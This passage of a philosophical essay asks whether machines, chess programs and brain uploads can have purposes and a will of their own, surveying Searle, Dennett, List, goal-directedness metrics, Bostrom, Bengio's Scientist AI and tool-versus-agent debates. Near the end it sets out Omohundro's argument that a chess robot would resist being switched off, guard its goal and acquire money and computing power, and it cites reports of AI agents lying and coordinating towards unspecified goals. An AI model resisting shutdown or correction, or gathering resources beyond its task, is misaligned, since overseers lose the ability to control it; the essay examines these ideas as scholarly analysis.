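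Searle accepted that something other than living tissue could have purposes. In his 1980 paper on the Chinese room, quoted in course notes in the MIT Open Learning Library, he wrote that machines could think if they had "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". He told Kurzweil that an artificial brain might use a different chemistry. So he could agree with Chalmers that someone whose neurons were gradually replaced might keep her mind, if the substitutes did what neurons physically do. A scan that runs as software on an ordinary computer would not meet that condition.

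Even a moderate chance that Searle is right would matter to anyone thinking of being uploaded. Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, considers someone who is 80 per cent sure that computers can think. If she uploads and destroys her brain, she runs a 20 per cent risk of dying and leaving a mindless machine in her place. Agar thinks it would be irrational to upload, because by the time she could, medicine may offer her a very long and healthy life anyway. His argument would be less convincing to someone with a few weeks to live.

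Haugeland's argument need not exclude uploads. The upload of a woman who cared about her garden would have the memories and habits that went with caring, and if it had a body and a life that could go well or badly, it would have something to lose. However, Haugeland told Pagondiotis he was "quite confident" that computational machines cannot take responsibility, because people can refuse to follow a rule but a computer cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program.

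That reason doesn't apply well to an upload. When a soldier refuses an order to fire, his brain cells still follow the laws of physics and chemistry. An exact upload of him would also refuse, while its processor carried out every instruction. Haugeland criticised Searle for looking for understanding in the processor instead of the whole system, and his own remark about refusal seems to make the same mistake.

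Weizenbaum's distinction can be read in two ways. If no digital process can choose, an upload can't choose between two jobs, even if it weighs the same things as the original and worries about the same father. If choosing depends on having lived a human life, an upload would at least remember one. Dreyfus aimed his criticism mainly at programs that store facts and rules as symbols. A brain emulation copies cells instead, so it should preserve a chess master's perceptual skill. But Dreyfus's emphasis on skill suggests that the upload would need a body to use most of what it knew.

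On Hill's argument, an upload has a stronger claim to purposes than a chess program does, because the upload's goals would have come from the life of the person who was scanned. But she could say that these goals still express a will that existed before the machine. In that case, an upload's wish to see the sea would belong to the dead woman whose brain was scanned, even though the upload is the one now planning the trip.

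### Are human ends installed too?

People do not choose their first goals. Evolution made babies want milk and warmth, and parents and schools added much of the rest. If a goal that comes from outside is never one's own, it is hard to see how people could have any of their own.

Searle doesn't think it matters where a motive comes from. He told Almond that human and animal evolution had made consciousness necessary for feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. For him, hunger is a real motive because the animal feels it, however it arose. This view supports the claim that humans have real purposes, but it doesn't support the argument from origins. If a machine could be conscious, a desire that its programmers had installed could be as real as hunger.

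Haugeland answers that people can reject what others have instilled in them. They can distinguish what they are told to do from what they ought to do, and can take responsibility for what they value. In Pagondiotis's interview, Haugeland himself raised the obvious objection that a person who disobeys out of conscience may just be following a higher-priority rule. He dismissed the idea as "absurd, and even vile", which doesn't explain how refusal works.

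His case can be made with less indignation. A girl whose parents bring her up to take over the family farm may leave to study medicine, because helping her sick brother has come to matter more to her. She didn't choose her affection for her brother either, but her ends affect one another, and what she learns and feels can change any of them. In the simple chess program, nothing that happens in the search can alter the evaluation function. The program would keep the same goal after losing ten thousand games, and if the signs in the function were reversed, it would keep playing to lose.

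That program does differ from a person in this way, but the difference is one of design. Engineers might build a machine that revised its goals based on its other goals and its experience. They would not need to add this ability to an accurate upload of the farmer's daughter, because the copy would include whatever allowed her to change her mind about the farm.

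## The view that a chess program already has purposes

Other writers think a chess program already has purposes. They define purpose by what a system does, or by what best explains its behavior, so they don't require the consciousness or concern that Searle and Haugeland did. The idea goes back to the Second World War and weapons that could follow a target.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that the two men wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

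In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully by this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move towards no final state, even though someone designed it for a purpose. A gun does not qualify either, because its owner can just as well fire it at random.

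The torpedo steers by negative feedback, which means that its distance from the goal controls its corrections. If it points too far left, it turns right, and it turns less as the error shrinks. If the corrections are too strong, it overshoots, turns back harder, overshoots again and finally misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a very similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When one of these patients lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that voluntary movement depends on the same kind of control. Someone who takes a drink selects the purpose, and the right muscles contract without the person directing each one.

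The essay is inconsistent about whether purpose needs feedback. It suggests that all purposeful behaviour may require it, but a few lines later it counts a snake's strike as purposeful, even though the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it. A chess program has a kind of feedback anyway, because it works out a new move after each reply. It also predicts, and the essay ranks predictions by how much they account for. A cat that runs to where the mouse is going to be predicts one path, while a boy who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee two. The three men thought high orders of prediction might be part of what distinguishes humans from other mammals. A program that follows long chains of moves and replies would probably rank high on that scale.

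Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that these definitions were too broad. The essay he was criticising defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so a motionless object such as a lamp post behaves whenever a bus passes it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

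The lamp post example does little to weaken the essay's account, because the essay attributes purpose only to objects that supply the energy for what they do. It is harder to say which result of an object's behavior is its goal. A torpedo that hits a ship has also used up its fuel and destroyed itself, and we call the ship its goal partly because we know what navies want. Feedback narrows the choice, since the torpedo turns when the ship turns. But if the torpedo steers by sound, its goal could equally be the noise of the engines, and we couldn't tell which until the ship dropped a noisy decoy.

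In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor's objections, Rosenblueth and Wiener describe a car chasing a man along a road to run him down. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they ask what important difference it makes to our analysis whether a human being or a set of sensors and mechanical controls is steering the car. It may make none for predicting the car's path. But a human driver who hates the man will go on hating him after he escapes over a fence, and may look for him again next week. The 1943 definition covers the chase but not the hatred, so it defines goal-directed behaviour rather than having ends of one's own.

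### Dennett's chess-playing computer

Daniel Dennett used a chess-playing computer to explain three ways of predicting what something will do. One of them, the physical stance, applies the laws of physics to the thing's parts. Dennett called this "the standard laborious method of the physical sciences" (quoted in *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). For a chess computer, it would mean following the current through every circuit, which would take an opponent too long to do during a game.

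When we take the design stance, we predict what a thing will do by assuming that it works as designed. Someone who has read the program's code could work through the three-move tree from the first section as the program does and predict that it will play B. When we take the intentional stance, we ignore the code and suppose that the machine knows the rules, wants to win and will do whatever serves that aim best. A decent player who takes this stance predicts B in a few seconds.

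The intentional stance is quick, but it works only as long as the machine does the sensible thing. If a programming error makes the machine overlook castling, a person who knows about the error can predict the blunder, while a person who relies on the machine's wish to win can't. If someone spills coffee into the machine, only physics can predict what it will do.

Many people would accept this as a convenient way of talking but add, with Searle, that the machine doesn't really want anything. Dennett thinks wanting is nothing more than behaving in ways that are usefully explained by desires. On his view, we ascribe desires to other people because doing so makes sense of what they do, and we find nothing more when we look inside them. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's description of a human cell as "a mindless mechanism". If our cells are mindless too, a machine's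 mindless parts don't rule out its having desires. Dennett therefore defines an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

The word "voluminously" rules out many attributions of purpose. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it falls along a parabola, which Newton's laws already predict. Assuming that a chess program wants to win, however, lets an observer predict that it will make sensible moves in thousands of positions the observer has never seen.

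However, we can also know about desires without predicting behavior. A woman who longs for the sea usually knows it without having to watch herself buy train tickets. Dennett could answer that people are often wrong about their own motives, and Feynman gave some reasons to agree. But being sometimes wrong about a feeling is different from having no feeling, and Dennett's definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

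If he is right, an accurate upload has the original's desires, because the same desires predict what it will do. An upload that sat idle after a faulty scan would be easy to predict without mentioning desires.

### Choice in a deterministic machine

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued that a fully deterministic machine could have a simple kind of free will if it generates several possible actions, compares their consequences and picks one. The program in the first section does this with moves A, B and C. A policy doesn't, because it never generates A or C as options. McCarthy's account therefore distinguishes between two machines that someone taking the intentional stance would treat alike.

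McCarthy treats knowing that one has a choice as a further ability. The chess program can compare moves A and B without representing that A was open to it. After a game, a human player can think that she could have taken the rook. She may regret not taking it, and may take it next time. Programmers could give a machine something similar by having it store the moves it rejected and use them to decide how to play later.

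Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, requires more for free will than McCarthy does. He sets three conditions. The agent must act towards goals on the basis of its beliefs and desires (intentional agency), it must have more than one course of action open to it (alternative possibilities), and its own mental states must make the difference to what it does (causal control).

List explains causal control with the example of a committee vote. A member who intends to vote yes raises her arm. She would not have raised it without that intention, and with it she would still have raised her arm if circumstances had been slightly different, for example if she had sat in another chair. The exact state of every neuron in her brain would be a worse explanation, because many of those details could have been different without changing her vote. A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp doesn't meet the conditions,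 and judges treat him differently from someone who planned to break it.

It is hard to see how a deterministic machine could have alternative possibilities, because its exact state and input allow only one next step. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose we describe a chess program by the position on the board, its aim and its main beliefs about the game. Many exact states of the circuits fit that description, and some may lead to one move and some to another, so more than one move is possible at this level. List makes the same argument about people and their neurons.

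List argues that the coarser description is the one that explains what agents do, so the possibilities it leaves open are the ones that matter for choice. He is answering the objection that these possibilities reflect only our ignorance, as when we say a coin under a cup could be heads or tails because nobody has looked. He also cites a survey in which nearly 60 per cent of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists, people who think free will and determinism can both be real. They need not all accept his account of alternatives, and some think free will doesn't require alternatives.

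Dennett defines agency in terms of successful explanation, which seems to make agency depend on the observer. List revises this by treating successful explanation as evidence of agency. Physicists similarly believe in gravity because it explains so much, but gravity doesn't consist in their explanations.

List does not attribute free will to a chess computer, even though it appears to have options, a goal and a way of choosing. We can explain its play equally well without mentioning choice, by saying that it goes from one board position to the next by a fixed rule. This explanation is by some standards simpler, so List thinks that calling the machine a choice-making agent would credit it with richer abilities than it plausibly has.

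The fixed rule is simple only if it can be stated briefly. As a table, it would need a line for every possible position, more than any library could hold. The short version is "play the move that scores highest", but List concedes in a footnote that a rule which needs the original scoring function may not eliminate choice. His comparison with a driving licence raises another problem, because many people can drive without one. Similarly, if the need for an intentional explanation is only evidence of agency, the absence of that need can't prove that a chess computer has none. His criterion works better as advice about when to ascribe agency, and that advice may vary from program to program. He would ascribe agency to an AI system so complex that no other kind of explanation was practical, and a large trained network comes closer to that than a few pages of code.

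Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher, goes further. In a 2025 article that draws on List's three conditions, he argues that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". In such an agent, software repeatedly calls a language model to choose the next step of a task. List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but List aims to supply criteria and doesn't claim that any current system meets them. He would also drop the word "functional", because it suggests a lesser kind of free will than some "physical" kind, and he thinks free will was never a matter of physics. Finding out whether language models have goals stable enough for free will requires testing how they behave.

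### The thermostat

If we can say that a chess program wants to win, it seems we can also say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, since it detects that the room is too cold and turns on the heating. Critics think this comparison refutes the whole approach, because nobody feels sorry for a thermostat in a cold room. Dennett accepted the comparison and called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. List excludes the thermostat for the same reason he excludes the chess computer.

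Orseau and colleagues turned the dispute into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description, fitted to the same behaviour. A "device" follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" does whatever serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules on the list, and let G be its probability if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals. If we start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

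P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

The general version gives longer descriptions less weight at the start. The two descriptions of a thermostat then end up with nearly equal weight, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally short.

They tried the method on a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chose each step based on its last step and whatever was directly in front of it, while described as an agent, it was heading for one of the balloons. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

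| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect one to the magenta balloon, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would have been unlikely to lead there. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although one might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

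On this approach, a chess program may well be an agent. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, which can play Go at a high level without any search. Describing it as a device would require listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. There is therefore a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward the network even though it only reacts to the current position, which means that an agent in this sense need not plan.

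Whether a system counts as an agent, however, depends on how one scores the two descriptions. A device's rule can contain a general-purpose planner with a goal attached, as a classical chess program's does. The planner adds only a fixed amount to the length of the description, so if only length counts, the agent description can never beat the device description by more than that amount. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for computing time too, but then almost anything might look like an agent, so they suggest a handicap for agents to compensate. They acknowledge that the result depends on such choices, calling it a subjective probability that reflects what the observer knows and assumes.

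### Goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, but they ask how strongly a system pursues a goal instead of whether it is an agent. They measure how much better we can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

To do this, they need a model of someone who pursues the goal with more or less skill. For each level of success, they take the most random way of choosing that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision among n options, where U(d) is the value of option d, the model chooses d with probability

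p_β(d) = exp(β·U(d)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′))

where the sum runs over all the options. The number β stands for skill. At β = 0 the model picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more and more reliably. The score of a system is then

score = max over β of E[ log₂ p_β(d) − log₂(1/n) ]

where E is the average over the system's actual choices. For a series of decisions, the score adds up the terms for each of them, and the model takes later consequences into account.

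Suppose a player has four moves, one of which is the best. If he always plays it, the prediction improves as β grows, and p_β for that move approaches 1. His score is log₂ 1 − log₂(1/4) = 0 + 2 = 2 bits. If he plays at random, the best prediction is β = 0, and his score is log₂(1/4) − log₂(1/4) = 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that these are the limits for any system with four options, though they use natural logarithms, which makes their upper limit 1.39.

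The score falls quickly between the limits. If the best move is worth 1 and the other three 0, a player who finds the best move half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the rest scores about 0.21 bits. In an example from the paper, a mouse has to go left or right to reach some cheese. A mouse that always chooses correctly scores 1 bit, and one that chooses correctly four times out of five scores about 0.28.

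A player who always chose the single worst move would also score 2 bits. Reversing the sign in the chess program's evaluation function would therefore leave its score for winning unchanged, even though the program would now play to lose. MacDermott and colleagues point this out. The score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and losing every game takes as much care as winning every game. For readers who find this odd, they suggest putting a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

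A partial answer to the thermostat objection is that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and a thermostat has only a little. It has two options, so it can score at most 1 bit per decision. But a high total over many decisions doesn't make something a sophisticated pursuer of goals. A thermostat that decides once a minute could score 1,440 bits in a day, while a chess program with thirty legal moves at each of forty turns could score at most about 196 bits in a game.

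The score also drops when a goal is easy, just as beating a beginner is little evidence that a grandmaster is trying. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to reach a goal region and avoid a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. Enlarging the region lowered the agent's score for reaching it, even though the agent still behaved perfectly, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded.

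Someone must also decide which outcomes to look at. If the "goal" is to perform exactly the actions a system performs, every system that never varies its response gets the maximum score, so a clock could get the maximum score for showing the time. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only the effects of actions. An observer can also overlook the real goal. A program that tries to make games last as long as possible might score poorly for winning, and an observer who measured only winning would think it had no goal.

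*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds and finds related difficulties in looking for goals inside a network. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be too strong, since two researchers who agree on the outcomes, options and situations will calculate the same score. But the score depends on those choices, and List's realism requires some reason to think that one set of choices is right and the others wrong.

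### Where drive and own ends drop out

None of these accounts requires drive. List considers the objection that many AI systems act only when prompted. For this reason, the philosopher Sven Nyholm treats what they do as a collaboration that humans initiate and supervise. List answers that such a system has free will while it is choosing and may be on standby the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for long periods and deals with threats nobody defined beforehand. He thinks the capacity for initiative comes in degrees.

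That defence of free choice is reasonable, but a hibernating animal wakes up in spring without being told to. An upload of the kind Szabo feared, intelligent but with no motives of its own, could meet List's conditions whenever someone gave it a task and do nothing between tasks.

The score in bits has the same gap, because it starts from decisions the system already faces. The retired man from the first section would score close to the maximum for planning his train journey. If we also counted every minute he spends in his chair as a decision to sit or get up, he would score close to the maximum for wanting to stay seated, whether he likes his chair or lacks the drive to leave it.

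A goal-directedness score can't show whose ends a system serves. The calculation is the same whether the value function U describes what the player wants or what the person paying him wants. The score also doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to the player. Doubling every value in U leaves the score unchanged, because halving β then gives the same predictions. MacDermott and colleagues wanted this property, since utilities have no natural unit. But it means that a player who would be heartbroken to lose gets the same score as one who wouldn't mind, if they make the same moves.

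## The view that intelligence needs no will

Some writers think that intelligence and will are separate, so a machine could be highly intelligent without any drive or goals of its own. They do not see this lack as a defect, and several of them want engineers to build machines this way. If they are right, an upload without a will might still be as intelligent as the person it came from.

### Goals in the definition of intelligence

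The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also give a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves that environment's weight. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so the formula is a definition rather than a practical test.

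Suppose a simple environment takes 5 bits to describe and a game like chess takes 15. A machine that plays the game perfectly but fails at everything else scores 1/32,768. A crude learner that gets half the reward in the simple environment and none in the game scores 1/64, 512 times as much. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a program that just keeps a table of its past actions and the rewards that followed.

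The goal comes from outside the system, through the reward. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal with treats, where the trainer decides which tricks earn a treat. So the definition requires someone to supply a goal, but the goal need not matter to the system except through the reward.

However, the system must pursue the reward. An upload that understood every environment perfectly but ignored the rewards could score as badly as one that understood nothing. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective, or with no desire to use its intelligence, but they say nobody could observe that intelligence. This claim is too strong, because the retired man in his chair shows that he can plan as soon as his daughter telephones, and doctors have met patients like him. The formula also doesn't account for drive, because the environment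 acts first and the agent only has to respond.

Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, prefers to define intelligence in terms of complex goals in complex environments, according to *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015). *Open Ended Intelligence* finds all definitions of this kind problematic. Goertzel's version makes the test harder, but someone other than the system can still set the goals.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill. Engineers can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or enough training data, so he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If one student plays chess well after fifty games and another needs five thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition, other things being equal. We rightly take a human champion to be intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess.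 When a program plays chess well, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the researchers who made it. Searle also credited Deep Blue's engineers, but he did so because he thought the machine understood nothing.

Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't require a will either, since a teacher can choose the tasks. But a pupil who learns quickly in class and never opens a book at home may end up knowing less than a slower, more curious one. An upload without drive could likewise have all of the original's ability to learn but no inclination to use it.

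### Hume and Bostrom on reason and goals

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason discovers what is true and what leads to what, but never moves anyone to act without desire. A woman at a party may know that the last bus leaves at ten, but she will go to the bus stop only if she wants to go home. Hume called reason the slave of the passions and said it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

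Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine might have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. The chess program with its signs reversed is a small example of the thesis.

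Neither Hume nor Bostrom shows that a mind can have no goal at all. Bostrom's thesis is about which final goal a system has, and he assumes it has one. Hume thought that even inquiry depends on a passion. He included a section on curiosity in his account of the passions and compared philosophy to hunting. If he was right, a mind without desires would soon stop finding things out.

A chess program gives better evidence that foresight can exist without preference. Suppose its makers assign 0 to every position at the end of the three-move tree. The worst case for A, B and C is then 0, and the program has no reason to choose any of them. It can still list the opponent's replies and correctly predict the board after each. But that tree has only six endings, and in a real game a program needs some way to judge which lines are worth following.

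### Why anyone would leave the will out

In his essay *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), the novelist Charles Stross argued that people don't want machines with desires of their own. ("Singularity" here means a sudden break in history caused by machines far more intelligent than people.) Human intelligence evolved to keep primates alive, and much of what came with it is useless to an employer. Stross did not want his self-driving car to argue about where to go or his robot housekeeper to spend the day watching television. He also thought a conscious machine would raise awkward questions, such as whether switching it off was murder. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his prediction of "increasingly solicitous machines" that respond to people's needs.

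This argument is about demand, which is more varied than Stross allowed. Some people would like a machine companion with a personality and wishes. More importantly, a firm may want a machine that works towards the firm's goals for days without asking for instructions. Ramez Naam, another novelist, argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that very little work on human-level AI was going on because there was a lack of incentives. That is no longer true, since the leading companies now compete to build systems that plan and act by themselves. Most of their customers presumably still want the machine to carry out their wishes, as Stross said, but training may not produce what they want. Bengio wrote in a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, that AI agents had recently coordinated towards "goals nobody had specified".

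Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, described an alternative to such agents in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task. A hospital might use one service to read scans, another to suggest treatments and a third to check for dangerous combinations of drugs, while a doctor decides what to do. Each service finishes when it has delivered its answer. Together, such services could match or exceed human ability in every field, including the development of new AI services, although none would have a long-term goal. Drexler accepts that someone could assemble an agent from these services, but he thinks nobody needs one to get the benefits of advanced AI.

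### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most developed plan for a machine without goals comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. One part would generate theories and weight them by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. Another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions.

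Bengio and colleagues say that a full agent needs intelligence, actions it can take and a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which sorts things into categories, has no preference if it learns only to report accurate probabilities, but it acquires one if its makers give one category twice the weight of another.

The difference shows up in the numbers. Suppose that 30 per cent of a group of similar shadows on lung scans are tumours. In standard training, a program that reports a probability q of a tumour gets a penalty of −log q if there is one and −log(1 − q) if there isn't. Its average penalty is lowest when q = 0.3, the true rate. If its makers multiply the penalty for tumours by w, and p is the true rate, the best answer becomes

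q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 2 and p = 0.3, this is 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. A hospital might welcome the extra caution, but the number no longer reflects only the facts.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a system announced that a candidate was certain to lose, her supporters might stay home. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking for predictions about a world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it can't make its forecasts come true.

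Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, added a proof that, under stated assumptions, the training they describe is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed that x" from "x". If a diary contained the words "I don't want to die", the system would learn to explain why the diarist wrote them, instead of learning to write such things itself. Training would also never reward the system for what happened after it gave an answer. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that few possible predictors do so and that nothing in the training favours them.

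So far, the system is only a design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm for it. The proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that contain the predictor. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its researchers are now working on agentic extensions and have proposed experiments to test the assumptions. An enthusiastic Be Giant article, *How to keep AI in check?*, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would begin as guardrails, which estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high.

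LawZero's design principle is that understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can be separated from any preference about what happens. This claim goes further than Hume's or Bostrom's, and only a very capable working system could confirm it. Even then, a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what someone with a certain goal would do next, doing it and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues described this risk in 2025. The user and predictor together would plan, although the predictor would still have no goals of its own.

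### Will and emotion as parts of intelligence

Some researchers think that a mind without a will would have poor understanding too. In *Model of models*, Komarovsky (2023) presents a cognitive architecture, a general plan of how the parts of a mind fit together. He calls will "very fundamental to our intelligence" and complains that AI researchers hardly mention it. In his account, what we want affects how we interpret things as well as what we do. A hungry walker might notice the blackberries in a hedge, while a botanist might notice a rare fern in the same hedge.

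A shorter paper on the same architecture, *Purposeful and Operation-based Cognitive System for AGI* (2023), explains how a will would guide problem-solving. A main will produces smaller ones, and these produce still smaller ones, until the system has a sequence of actions. For example, someone who wants to visit her sister has to reach the station, and to do that she has to find her keys. The paper also treats the search for the simplest model that makes sense of everything as our main cognitive will. If that search counts as a will, a Scientist AI has one, because it looks for simple theories that fit its data. But this will is a preference among theories and includes no wish about how the world should turn out.

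The evidence for Komarovsky's view is thin. He assumes in his model that will guides thinking, and he describes will and knowledge as separate things that a mind learns to align. If they are separate, it seems possible to have knowledge without will, though the knowledge might be hard to use. He also describes his intelligent machine as a data-processing tool with no awareness, so what he means by will is far from what Searle meant by a motive.

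Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a better argument. In 1968 he had defined AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence in humans, which leaves out emotion. But in *The Society of Mind* (1986) he wrote that the question was whether machines could be intelligent without any emotions. He noted that "machinelike" can mean either having no interest in anything, and so wandering from one thing to another, or being fixed on a single aim, and that both suggest stupidity. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006) he described emotions as ways of thinking, each of which turns some of the mind's resources on and others off. For example, a frightened hiker stops admiring the view and looks for a way down.

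Minsky's argument supports the view that a mind needs something to set priorities, interrupt work and decide when to give up, but it doesn't show that this has to feel like anything. An engineer could write a rule that drops a line of search after a minute without progress, and the rule would do part of what boredom does for a person. It is an open question whether such rules could fully replace emotion in a mind that deals with everything a person does. If they can't, an upload that lost its emotions would become less intelligent as well as less motivated.

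### Do tools lose to agents?

The independent writer Gwern Branwen accepts that people could build AI without goals but doubts that such AI would stay competitive. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) responds to Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity evaluator and had suggested that AI could work like a map program, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. Branwen uses "tool" for a system that only gives advice and "agent" for one that chooses its own actions.

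He gives two reasons why agents should outcompete tools. Agents are faster, because a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. A share-trading program that asked for approval before each trade would lose to one that didn't. Agents can also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from, which calculations to run and what to try next.

To illustrate the second reason, suppose a laboratory has 1,024 solutions of a disinfectant in order of strength and wants to find the weakest one that kills a certain bacterium. A system that picks its own tests can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs 10 tests. A system that has to learn from the results of randomly chosen tests will usually need hundreds.

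Branwen's argument shows that people will probably build machines that plan and act, and Bengio and colleagues likewise warned in 2025 that competition between firms and countries favours more autonomous systems. But the argument doesn't show that these machines will have ends of their own. The system that tests disinfectants chooses experiments to answer a question its owner chose. As Bengio and colleagues argue, it could even be a tool that predicts what each test would reveal and recommends the most informative one to a person. Waiting for that person would slow the work, so Branwen's point about speed remains.

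### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a machine with one harmless goal could come to act as if it had a strong will. He imagined a robot whose only aim is to win at chess, and reasoned that it would behave this way unless its makers took special care.

The game-playing robot would improve itself and acquire computing power, and money to buy more, because better players win more games and players with more resources can search further. It would protect its goal, because it would win fewer games if someone changed it to prefer painting. It would also resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and thinks it has a one in ten chance of stopping its owner from switching it off. Resisting is then worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100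 expected wins, and giving in is worth none. The robot would resist without fearing death, because survival is only a means to something else, as in den Otter's argument with Yudkowsky.

If Omohundro is right, planning can produce something that looks much like drive. The robot would start earning money and try to keep people from unplugging it, though nobody asked it to do either. An upload with a single strong desire might do the same.

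His conclusion holds only if the robot values games it hasn't started yet, knows that it has an off switch and can do something that affects the switch. The three-move program meets none of these conditions. Its tree contains A, B and C and the replies to them, but not pulling the plug. Richard Loosemore, in an article for the technology-ethics institute IEET, accuses Omohundro of believing that every AI will turn into a psychopath however well people design it. This is unfair, because Omohundro says the danger arises without careful design.

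Omohundro also gave a reason to expect advanced machines in general to behave like his robot, which is that inconsistent preferences can be exploited. If a collector prefers a red stamp to a blue one, a blue to a green and a green to a red, a dealer can keep trading him the stamp he prefers for a small fee until he runs out of money. A theorem in decision theory shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain standards of consistency acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. It may therefore seem that any machine too clever to be exploited must be pursuing a goal.

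Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered this in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). The theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function can be about. For any system at all, we can define a function over complete histories h of what happens:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is one the system would take at that point, and 0 otherwise

Any system maximises a function that rewards exactly what it does. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that rewards those twitches, but it has no use for money or computing power. MacDermott and colleagues had to exclude goals of this kind from their measure for the same reason. To predict that a machine will seek resources, we need to know that it cares about results in the world, and consistency alone doesn't show that.

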